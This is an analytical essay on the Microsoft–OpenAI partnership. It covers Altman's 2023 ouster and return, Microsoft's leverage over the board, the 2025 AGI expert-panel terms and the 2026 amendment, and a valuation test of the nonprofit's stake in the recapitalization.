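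Microsoft had no right to stop the board from removing Altman. Replacing a chief executive was not one of the Major Decisions that GeekWire lists, and nobody consulted Microsoft. Murati called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Scott wrote that weekend that Murati had sounded "like she had been run over by a truck".

Brockman quit within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers. Scott told colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express their loyalty and say they would resign.

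#### Microsoft's new subsidiary

At 7:42 on Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman to arrange a call and said he had "one idea". By 8:25 that evening he had forwarded a plan from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., named for "responsible artificial intelligence", and could file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

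Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, as Nadella later confirmed in a deposition. That would have covered employees' pay and matched their unvested equity. It was nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft would not have acquired OpenAI's name, customers or ChatGPT.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too.

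Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk that would have kept employees at OpenAI. Someone who resigned alone would have given up equity and had to look for a job. The offer let employees move together and expect to recover much of what they had lost. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. In her account, it made the staff's threats much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

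Nadella described his motives differently. He told the court that employees were already planning to leave in large numbers, and that he didn't want recruiters to poach them or Altman to start a separate company. Hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", he said in his deposition, but losing them to competitors would have been worse. He also said he wanted to help OpenAI's board get control of its employees. His concern about losing the staff to competitors is believable, given the $25 billion estimate. His claim that he wanted to help the board is much less believable, because an open offer to hire the staff weakened the board's control over them.

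Many employees would probably have left even without Microsoft, since other AI companies wanted them and investors would have backed a new company under Altman. But those departures would have taken longer and cost employees more. The board might have had weeks, instead of four days, to explain its decision and persuade some of them to stay. It had also weakened its position by explaining so little. Nadella said he couldn't get a straight answer about the reasons and called the episode "amateur city". A fuller account would have given undecided employees a reason to wait, even if it might not have won over those loyal to Altman.

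#### The approach to Anthropic

During the crisis, OpenAI's board approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, citing a person with direct knowledge. Sutskever later testified that Anthropic had initially expressed "excitement", Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The merger could have made Amodei head of the combined company, but it never happened.

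This is the closest that OpenAI is known to have come to merging with a rival that presented itself as more cautious. The charter's promise may not have applied, because the board was looking for a way out of a leadership crisis and nothing in these accounts suggests it had decided that Anthropic was about to build AGI. A merger involving the for-profit would also have needed Microsoft's consent, under the veto that Amodei had objected to in 2019. Microsoft was then trying to get Altman back or hire his team, and had little reason to let Anthropic have OpenAI's staff and technology.

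#### The choice of new directors

By Tuesday, November 21, the negotiations were about who would sit on the board if Altman returned. Altman sent names to Nadella, Scott and Smith and asked for their reactions. When he asked whether one candidate would be acceptable, Nadella answered "No". Scott gave another a "strong no" and then a "Strong strong no".

The trial revealed that Nadella had opposed adding Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a venture investor who had been on Amazon's board, to the board (GeekWire). He testified that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

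Altman then proposed a board of Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo would keep a seat. Smith called Summers "smart but so mercurial" and thought it "too risky" to let him decide Altman's future. Altman wrote that he would accept Summers to save the company and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers' phone number. OpenAI announced Altman's return with the new board that night.

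Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Taylor, who now chairs the board, said the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones. Both statements describe the legal process correctly. Summers' appointment also shows that an objection from Microsoft wasn't always decisive.

But the outgoing directors were choosing from names that Altman had discussed with Microsoft, while Microsoft's offer to hire their staff was still open. If the board had ignored Nadella's suggestions, it would have run a serious risk that the company would collapse.

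Nadella objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Companies often avoid such directors, who might see a partner's confidential plans. But for a charity meant to put humanity's interests ahead of its investors', independence from Microsoft could have been an advantage. A director who knew Google's or Amazon's cloud business well might have helped OpenAI reduce its reliance on Azure.

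Nadella said he mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". He saw the problem as a lack of mature oversight, which was a reasonable criticism given how the directors had handled the dismissal. Still, an investor with a large financial interest helped decide what experience the charity's directors should have, and Toner and McCauley, two directors who had worked on AI governance or safety, lost their seats.

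The directors' vote to remove the chief executive was valid, and they kept all their legal powers afterward. They reversed it because the company they controlled was about to lose its staff to Microsoft, its main investor. No clause in the investment contracts addressed this danger. A promise by Microsoft not to recruit OpenAI's employees for a year after a change of chief executive might have helped, although California courts are often hostile to such agreements, and other companies could still have hired the staff.

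### What OpenAI held in return

Microsoft also depended heavily on OpenAI. In June 2019, when Microsoft was considering its first investment, Scott told its board in a confidential memo that the company was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and that building its own program would be "time-consuming and risky". Microsoft also needed a customer whose demands would show it what kind of computers to build. OpenAI may therefore have been in a stronger position in 2019 than it realized. But Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to develop the technology itself, so a tougher negotiation might have ended with no deal.

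Nadella called the later decision to invest a "one-way door". Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for its own researchers, so it gave scarce computing power to OpenAI and took on what he described as "a massive dependency". In an internal email from April 2022, he compared the partnership to IBM's early reliance on Microsoft for software, which had helped Microsoft become the more important company. He didn't want OpenAI to overtake Microsoft in the same way.

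Microsoft's spending grew far beyond the investment itself. Wetter testified that its total spending related to OpenAI, including data centers and hosting, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026. He put Microsoft's direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion through March 2025. Microsoft had to keep OpenAI healthy to earn a return on that spending.

OpenAI's only threat that could take effect quickly was that its board could declare AGI and stop Microsoft's access to the new technology. OpenAI could also put less effort into the partnership, compete with Microsoft for customers, or move to other cloud companies once its contract allowed, but these would work slowly. Microsoft could disrupt OpenAI within days. This difference mattered in November 2023, when the directors had to decide over a weekend and the following two days.

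In practice, OpenAI's management and staff held most of its leverage. Microsoft depended on Altman's team to keep producing better models, so it had a strong reason to side with that team against the nonprofit's directors. Greater reliance on OpenAI made Microsoft less able to tolerate a board that might interrupt OpenAI's work.

### Financing tied to a new structure

In late 2024, new investors began to make their money conditional on OpenAI giving up the structure that limited their returns. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, according to Ithildin. Investors in that round could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete a conversion by October 2026. Microsoft put in a further $750 million in late 2024, probably as part of the same round. That December, OpenAI announced the restructuring, which it called "Project Watershed" internally.

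SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, led a financing of up to $40 billion that OpenAI announced in March 2025. Part of the money depended on OpenAI recapitalizing by the end of that year, a much closer deadline than the previous one. According to GeekWire, the financing could not proceed without the recapitalization, but Field (2025), in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, says that OpenAI would have lost up to $10 billion. Field's version is more likely, because SoftBank and its partners had paid some of the money earlier in the year.

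These conditions strengthened Microsoft's position, although Microsoft hadn't set them. OpenAI needed the recapitalization to secure SoftBank's money, and Wetter confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft's 2019 consent right covered the recapitalization. A delay past December 31 would have cost OpenAI billions of dollars but Microsoft much less, since Microsoft would have kept its license, revenue share and capped interest.

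Microsoft did have reasons to agree, since the recapitalization would remove the cap on its returns and a better-funded OpenAI would buy more computing. Microsoft therefore had reason to seek concessions without letting the deal fail. The deal closed about two months before SoftBank's deadline. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint announcement began with a statement that Microsoft supported the recapitalization (Microsoft).

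OpenAI's general defense is that it could not have pursued its mission without this capital. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI has written that it realized in early 2017 it would need billions of dollars for computing, and has published an email in which Musk agreed that computing power must not be a constraint. Taylor told the court that access to a broad range of investors "significantly derisks our ability to achieve our mission over time".

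Microsoft never hid its purpose in funding OpenAI. Nadella testified that the funding had been commercial from the beginning, Quartz reports. OpenAI's need for capital is hard to dispute, but it does not explain every condition attached to the money. Even though it needed $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI could have asked for an exception to the merger veto, or for the right to buy computing elsewhere if Microsoft ran short. When it regained its freedom to choose suppliers in October 2025, it signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon within six days.

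The argument from necessity is stronger for 2024 and 2025. By then OpenAI was competing with companies that offered investors ordinary shares with no cap, and investors could reasonably ask for the same. The nonprofit's board could still have turned the money down, but OpenAI would have had to grow more slowly than its rivals. Once the board had accepted money with a deadline attached, OpenAI would lose billions of dollars it was already counting on if it kept the cap. To end the cap, it had to give Microsoft enough to obtain its consent.

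## The expert panel of 2025 and the end of the AGI exclusion in 2026

Microsoft's consent to the recapitalization came with a new commercial agreement, which the two companies announced on October 28, 2025. They published a summary but kept the contract private. Under the new terms, Microsoft would still have lost money and some of its rights after a declaration of AGI, but its license would no longer have excluded AGI itself.

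### The agreement of October 28, 2025

Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. The published terms gave neither the panel nor Microsoft a way to start the process, so OpenAI could apparently have built a system that met the definition and never declared it. In 2023 OpenAI had said the nonprofit's board would decide whether it had reached AGI. In 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI wrote only that "OpenAI" would make the declaration, which left unclear whether the nonprofit's directors or the company's management would decide.

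Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This was the biggest change, because the old license gave Microsoft no right to AGI. The companies didn't explain what the guardrails were or who would decide whether they were appropriate. The phrase offered little protection if Microsoft had the final say, but if OpenAI did, it could perhaps have held back a dangerous model until Microsoft accepted strict conditions.

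Microsoft's rights would stay exclusive until AGI, and Azure would remain the only cloud for OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models, until then too. On an earnings call the next day, Microsoft told investors that this exclusivity and the revenue share would last "until AGI or through 2030". The joint summary gives no such end date for either, but the contract probably included one, since companies have strong legal reasons to be accurate with investors.

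The revenue share would continue until the panel verified AGI, but OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period than before. The companies didn't say whether OpenAI would still owe any postponed payments after verification.

#### Research IP

Microsoft's rights to research IP would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The companies defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models, and included models meant only for research or internal use. They excluded model architecture, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so Microsoft kept its rights to these.

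In an online summary of the announcement, Lockwood asked whether Microsoft therefore had rights to both research and non-research IP on different terms. The natural reading is that Microsoft could use both but would lose its rights to the research methods sooner.

Journalists disagreed about Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's internal models. Field wrote that Microsoft could use even models that OpenAI built only for itself. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reported that Microsoft would not get the weights or core design of research models. The companies' wording supports Field on the main point, since it counts internal models as research IP, which Microsoft had rights to. But it's unclear what access to a model means if its weights belong to a different category.

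The question matters because a lab that reached AGI might keep the system private for months and use it for research. On Field's reading, Microsoft would have had rights to that system until the panel verified AGI. It would then have lost them unless OpenAI turned the system into a product. The new agreement may therefore have preserved a small part of the AGI exclusion, for systems OpenAI didn't sell.

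#### Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI

Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other companies. Wired had reported that the previous contract barred it from using OpenAI's intellectual property for that purpose. The new contract allowed this, but it set compute thresholds for models that Microsoft developed with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared. These thresholds apparently limited how much computing power Microsoft could use to train the models.

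The companies said the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. The limit would therefore not have affected a model of ordinary size in 2025, and it would have weakened each year as better methods let developers get more from the same computing power. Microsoft could also avoid the limit by working without OpenAI's technology, and it was already buying models from Anthropic.

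#### What OpenAI gained

OpenAI also gained the right to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst, told Nolan that Microsoft had been struggling to meet OpenAI's demand for computing anyway, and had traded exclusivity for long-term access to the technology. Kerravala thought Microsoft had gained more than it gave up.

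### What a declaration would have changed

| | Before October 28, 2025 | Under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The nonprofit's board, though a profit test reportedly needed Microsoft's approval | OpenAI declared, and the expert panel verified |
| Microsoft's right to the AGI system | None | Through 2032, with safety guardrails |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Didn't extend to AGI | Ended |
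| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Apparently none for AGI | Ended |
| Revenue share | Reportedly ended | Ended |
| How Microsoft could resist | A lawsuit, reportedly | Persuading the panel, if the panel heard from it |

A declaration of AGI under the October terms would still have been a serious commercial loss for Microsoft, but the company could have kept selling products built on AGI for years.

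The revenue share still gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to delay the panel's decision. At OpenAI's revenue rate in late 2025, each month the panel took to decide would have been worth roughly $330 million to Microsoft.

The wording of the compute thresholds may have worked against OpenAI. The thresholds applied "prior to AGI being declared", rather than until the panel verified AGI. Taken literally, this would have let Microsoft train models of any size with OpenAI's technology once OpenAI declared AGI, even if the panel later rejected the declaration. The summary was probably just loosely drafted, but a lawyer for OpenAI would have wanted to check the contract before the company declared AGI.

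### What the companies never published

When The Verge asked how the panel would be chosen, OpenAI declined to give details, Field reports. Neither company has since published the answers to several questions that could have decided the outcome:

- *Who chose the members?* In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one arbitrator, and those two pick a third. If the companies had used that method, the third member would probably have decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI. If OpenAI had chosen the whole panel, Microsoft would have gained little from having one.
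- *What was the standard of proof?* Some experts might accept that a system was more likely than not to be AGI and still refuse to call it beyond reasonable doubt.
- *What evidence could the panel demand?* It might have tested the system itself or had to rely on OpenAI's own results.
- *Was there a deadline?* Without one, a cautious or divided panel could have kept the revenue share going for months or years.
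- *Could either company appeal?* It's also unclear whether OpenAI could have declared AGI again after a rejection, perhaps with a slightly better model.
- *Which definition applied?* The companies didn't publish the definition in force or explain whether the profit test from 2023 had survived.

The most serious gap in the published terms was the definition of AGI. A panel can settle factual disputes, such as how often a system completes a job correctly, but the terms gave it no guidance on how to interpret the definition, such as whether physical work counts. Two equally honest and well-informed panels could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same system in 2026.

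### For and against outside verification

OpenAI's financial interest made it a poor judge of its own declaration. Field adds that one company's announcement of AGI could have huge effects on financial markets, so it makes sense to require outside input. A panel would also have been quicker than a lawsuit, and its members would have known more about AI than most judges.

Verification by the panel could also have helped the nonprofit. If its board had declared AGI on its own, Microsoft would have called the declaration a pretext, and many outsiders would have agreed. A declaration confirmed by independent experts would have been much harder to attack. If the 2023 profit test had given Microsoft a veto, as The Decoder's account implies, the panel moved the decision from an investor with a stake in the outcome to neutral experts.

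The opposing argument begins with the directors' legal duty to the nonprofit's mission. The panel's members would have been interpreting a commercial contract, and nothing in the published terms gave them a duty to the mission or allowed them to consider the consequences of being wrong.

A board responsible for safety could also have acted on a lower probability of AGI than a panel verifying a fact. If OpenAI had a system with a 30 percent chance of being AGI, a careful board could have treated that as reason enough to keep it out of commercial hands. A panel asked whether the system was AGI would have had to answer that it probably was not. Outside verification is well suited to preventing false declarations, which would cost Microsoft money, but it makes it more likely that the contract will treat a real AGI as an ordinary product.

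Nolan calls the panel a win for Microsoft, and in the bargaining it was. But the panel itself did limited damage to the mission because the companies had already made a more important change, which was to include models made after AGI in Microsoft's license. Microsoft could use AGI through 2032 no matter who declared it, so the declaration no longer determined who could sell AGI. Under the October terms, even a board with sole power to declare AGI could have done little more than end some payments and keep some research private.

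The objection would have been much stronger if the license had still excluded AGI, as it originally did, because a slow panel could then have left a dangerous system in Microsoft's products. A better design would have suspended Microsoft's access as soon as the board declared AGI and required the panel to rule within, say, 90 days, with OpenAI compensating Microsoft if the panel ruled against it. This would have protected Microsoft against a false alarm while still letting the board act quickly.

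### The Amazon dispute

The October terms lasted six months. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, became the exclusive outside distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing teams of AI agents (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's own chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. But Azure was still supposed to be the only cloud for OpenAI's API.

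On February 27, the day OpenAI announced its new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026). The companies wrote that nothing in those announcements changed the October terms, and that deals like Amazon's "were always contemplated under our agreements". Microsoft kept its exclusive license, and its revenue share included income from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds. The companies also wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same.

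The companies' explanation depended on the word "stateless". A stateless API handles each request separately and keeps no memory of earlier ones. For example, a program sends a contract to a model, gets back a summary, and the exchange is over. An agent that spends two days rewriting a company's software has to keep track of its files, progress and earlier decisions, so the service that runs it must store this state. Azure was the exclusive cloud for stateless API calls to OpenAI's models, including any that came from the work with Amazon. This seemed to leave room for Amazon to run the parts of an agent service that stored its state.

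That distinction works in theory but is hard to maintain in a product, because an agent makes many requests to a model during a task, and each could count as a stateless call. Microsoft could argue that Amazon was selling access to OpenAI's models under another name, while OpenAI could argue that customers were buying a different service that included the model as one component.

The joint statement settled the matter only briefly. In March, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI for breach of its exclusive cloud partnership, according to CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*. Microsoft never sued. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, identifies OpenAI's plan to sell through AWS as the immediate trigger for new negotiations, which Altman and Nadella reportedly conducted personally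 over several weeks.

A disagreement over cloud sales therefore led the companies to drop terms that OpenAI had once presented as protection for its mission. None of these accounts suggests that either company reopened the contract because it thought AGI was near or found the panel unworkable. But the companies had to address AGI when they renegotiated exclusivity, because the exclusive rights lasted until AGI.

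### The amendment of April 27, 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the amended agreement in five short points, and the word AGI did not appear in any of them. These were the main changes:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| License to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's sales through other clouds | API products only on Azure | All products on any cloud |
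| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total limit |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Continued | Ended |

Microsoft remained OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new OpenAI products would appear first on Azure unless Microsoft could not support them and chose not to. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. That share had been 20 percent, according to figures from The Information cited by The Decoder.

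Nadella described the result to investors that week as a frontier model that was "royalty-free, with all the IP rights" through 2032, as quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*. He added that Microsoft fully planned to exploit it.

Making Microsoft's license non-exclusive helps the mission in one way, by removing an obstacle to OpenAI sharing its models with a safer rival, as its charter might require, or with a public research institute. OpenAI's own investors might still object.

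#### Why observers concluded that the AGI exclusion had ended

The companies wrote that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead, "as far as I can tell", and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. Foley read it the same way. Stratechery, a technology business newsletter, wrote that OpenAI was releasing Microsoft from the clause and that the agreement would now run through 2032 "no matter what".

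They inferred this from a short announcement, but the inference is sound for everything the announcement covers. Under the October terms, AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive license, Azure's API exclusivity and the revenue share. The April amendment ended the exclusive rights immediately and gave the revenue share a fixed end date, so a declaration of AGI could no longer change any of them.

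The phrase "AGI clause" obscures the order of events. OpenAI gave up the AGI exclusion in its original sense in October 2025, when it extended the license to models made after AGI. The April 2026 amendment removed most of the remaining effects that a declaration of AGI could have had. The October change was therefore more important for keeping AGI out of one company's products, while the April amendment mattered more for the financial terms.

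#### The $38 billion limit

The companies did not publish the limit on OpenAI's payments. The Information reported the $38 billion figure on May 11, 2026, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the figure or get a response from either company.

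At a rate of 20 percent, OpenAI would reach the $38 billion limit after earning $190 billion in revenue. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), an analyst note from a financial data company, estimates this will happen around 2028. The date would be earlier if the limit also counts money OpenAI paid before the amendment, which is not public.

PitchBook argues that without the limit, OpenAI could not cover its costs from its own cash before its spending commitments peak. Reuters points out that a limit also makes OpenAI easier to sell to public investors. Under the October terms, a buyer of its shares would have had to guess when a panel with unknown members would apply an unpublished definition, with billions of dollars a year at stake.

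In return, OpenAI gave up the terms in force before April, under which a verified declaration of AGI would have ended the payments. On PitchBook's estimate, OpenAI would have paid less under the old terms only if the panel had verified AGI before about 2028. That was possible by OpenAI's own forecasts, since it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But OpenAI would have had to convince the panel, and the old terms did not cap the payments if it failed. Most investors valued a reported saving of $97 billion through 2030 much more than a chance at an early declaration.

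The exchange is harder to value for the nonprofit. It holds shares in the company, so it benefits when the company pays Microsoft less. But money was never the main reason the clause mattered to the mission, and the published terms gave the nonprofit no new power over AGI in return.

### The panel and research IP since April

Neither company has announced any appointments to the expert panel, and OpenAI has never announced a formal declaration of AGI for a panel to verify. The February statement confirmed that the process was still formally in place four months after the companies agreed to it. They may have planned to choose members only after a declaration, as companies with an arbitration clause do when they appoint arbitrators once a dispute arises.

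The panel might still help determine when Microsoft's rights to research IP end. In October 2025 the companies had agreed that those rights would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030. They didn't mention research IP in their five-point announcement in April. Terms that an amendment doesn't change normally stay in force, so the rights probably continue, and the panel may still be able to end them early. But the companies could have changed the terms without announcing it. Nadella's "all the IP rights" could include research methods or refer only to models and products.

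If the research IP term survives unchanged, OpenAI still has a reason to declare AGI, because verification would stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's newest methods. That reason has become stronger as the companies compete more directly. Dellinger (2026) reported in June, in *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*, that Microsoft has set out to show it can reach superintelligence by itself. The compute thresholds on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology are another term from October that neither company mentioned in April.

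OpenAI's leaders have begun to talk about AGI as if it were here. In September 2026, around the release of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that "we're into the AGI era now". He thought that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. The interviewer said he thought AGI was finally out of the Microsoft agreement. Brockman did not correct him, but he was answering a different question.

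Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have formally declared AGI after Brockman's remark and asked the panel to end the revenue share. Microsoft would then have had good reason to demand the definition and the evidence. By September, the revenue share no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived.

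Neither company has announced another amendment as of early December 2026, and the partnership still brings Microsoft a lot of revenue. In the quarter that ended on September 30, OpenAI brought it more revenue than either Xbox or search and advertising did, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). The fate of research IP may become clear if OpenAI goes public, because US securities rules generally require a company to file its most important contracts, although it can black out some commercial details. OpenAI's June filing was confidential. On the day OpenAI announced it, Altman set a goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products would let it sell the same technology through 2032.

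## What replaced the cap in the 2025 recapitalization

On October 28, 2025, the day it announced Microsoft's new license, OpenAI replaced its capped interests with ordinary shares. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps and received a fixed fraction of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the exchange if OpenAI met certain conditions. Those conditions now protect the mission in place of the old investment terms.

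### Who received what

OpenAI gives the division of the company at closing. The values below use the price of about $500 billion that investors were then paying.

| Holder | Stake | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit | 26 percent, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27 percent | $135 billion |
| Employees, former employees and other investors | 47 percent | $235 billion |

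All of these shares receive a proportional part of the profits, with no cap. The nonprofit now gets 26 cents of every dollar that OpenAI distributes to its shareholders. Under the old terms, it would have received about 2 cents of the first dollar and all of the trillionth.

GeekWire reports that the memorandum Microsoft signed with OpenAI in September 2025 set Microsoft's share at 32.5 percent, and that the SoftBank financing diluted this to 27 percent. If the financing diluted the nonprofit's share by the same proportion, the nonprofit previously held about 31 percent.

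Microsoft and OpenAI's joint announcement attributed the drop in Microsoft's stake from 32.5 percent to about 27 percent to recent funding rounds, which matches the court filings that GeekWire used. A critical essay by thezvi is therefore probably mistaken in suggesting that 3 points of Microsoft's stake came out of the nonprofit's share. The suggestion rests on the calculation that if Microsoft held 32.5 percent before the nonprofit received its 26 percent, Microsoft should have ended up with 24 percent.

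### The warrant

A warrant is a right to buy shares in the future at a set price. The nonprofit's warrant pays only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in late 2040. That requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. Starting from a valuation of $500 billion, OpenAI would have to be worth at least $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares in the meantime.

The further the share price is above the threshold when the warrant expires, the more shares the nonprofit receives. OpenAI has not published the number of shares, so these figures are invented. Suppose a share was worth $100 in 2025 and the warrant covers 60 million shares at $1,000 each. If the price is $900 in 2040, the nonprofit gets nothing. At $1,200, it gains $200 on each share, or $12 billion, which it could take as 10 million shares. At $2,000, it gains $60 billion, or 30 million shares.

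The warrant restores a little of what the nonprofit lost. Like the old claim, it pays off in extreme futures, where it would give the nonprofit some part of the value above roughly $5 trillion. At the end of 2025, the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Those rights are almost certainly the warrant.

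Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the condition as a tenfold increase *within* 15 years, and warns that this could lead the nonprofit to favor speed when caution would better serve the public. On OpenAI's description, only the price at the end of the 15 years counts, so reaching the target early would earn nothing extra, which weakens the worry about speed. The nonprofit would still have a financial reason to want the company as large as possible by 2040, and the people who run the nonprofit also decide whether to halt the company's products.

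### The banks' valuations and the market's

Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion during the negotiations. Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion.

Each bank's figure suited its client. Investors with capped interests came ahead of the nonprofit's residual claim, so a lower valuation gave them a larger share of the company. Microsoft's original target of $92 billion is 61 percent of $150 billion but 26 percent of $353 billion. The banks may also have made different forecasts, but such a wide gap shows that the parties had a lot of room to bargain.

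Investors soon paid more than either estimate. Altman said in a deposition that $500 billion was the "willing buyer-willing seller market price" and that he wouldn't argue with it. But that price is an imperfect measure of the old company's worth, because the buyers knew OpenAI planned to remove the cap and were paying for shares without one.

OpenAI's valuation has kept rising. It reached $852 billion in the first half of 2026, and the company is now trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered both figures when investors showed less interest than it expected.

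### Testing whether the nonprofit got a fair price

A simple model compares the nonprofit's share before and after the recapitalization. Let *V* be the total value OpenAI can distribute to its owners and *C* the total of all the caps. Under the old terms, the nonprofit received *V* − *C* if *V* was greater than *C*, and nothing otherwise. It now receives 0.26*V*. The two amounts are equal when *V* = *C*/0.74.

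With C at $100 billion, that point is about $135 billion:

| Distributable value (V) | Old claim (V − C) | New stake (0.26V) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $353 billion | $253 billion | $92 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

On these numbers, the nonprofit exchanged a claim worth $400 billion at the market price for a stake worth $130 billion. But the caps were due to rise by 20 percent a year, so C would have been $173 billion after three years, $249 billion after five and $516 billion after nine. If OpenAI was still worth $500 billion after nine years and had paid investors nothing, the old claim would have been worthless. The nonprofit's share of the company would have grown only if OpenAI's value rose by more than 20 percent a year.

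#### Using the targets from the trial

The real caps were well above $100 billion. The targets disclosed at the trial came to $275 billion, of which about $269 billion belonged to investors and employees. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine had earlier estimated $272 billion, as thezvi notes. The next table uses $269 billion, then the same sum after one annual increase, since at most one could have taken effect by October 2025.

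| Distributable value | Old claim, no increase | Old claim, one increase | New stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion (Morgan Stanley's range) | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | $39 billion |
| $353 billion (Goldman Sachs) | $84 billion | $30 billion | $92 billion |
| $500 billion (market price) | $231 billion | $177 billion | $130 billion |

The exchange looks generous to the nonprofit at either bank's valuation but poor at the market price, where the shortfall is between $47 billion and $101 billion. Adding the $26.8 billion warrant to the new stake closes less of the smaller gap than it appears to. The warrant's value comes entirely from the chance that OpenAI becomes far more valuable than $500 billion, and that chance also made the old claim more valuable.

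A price of $500 billion is an average over many possible futures, and the value of the old claim depended on how widely those futures were spread. Suppose OpenAI had an even chance of being worth $1 trillion or nothing. With C at $269 billion, the old claim would have been worth half of $731 billion, or about $366 billion. If OpenAI instead had a 1 in 10 chance of being worth $5 trillion and was otherwise worthless, the old claim would have been worth $473 billion. OpenAI's average value is $500 billion in both cases, so the 26 percent stake is worth $130 billion in both.

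#### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is the money invested after 2023. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI never disclosed the final caps, so outsiders can't make a full assessment. If $40 billion of later investment had carried a 6x cap, like Microsoft's last one, C would have risen by $240 billion to about $509 billion. The old claim would then have been worth nothing if OpenAI was certain to be worth exactly $500 billion, but it would still have had value if OpenAI's eventual worth was uncertain.

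The model also ignores timing. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have waited years for its money while the caps rose.

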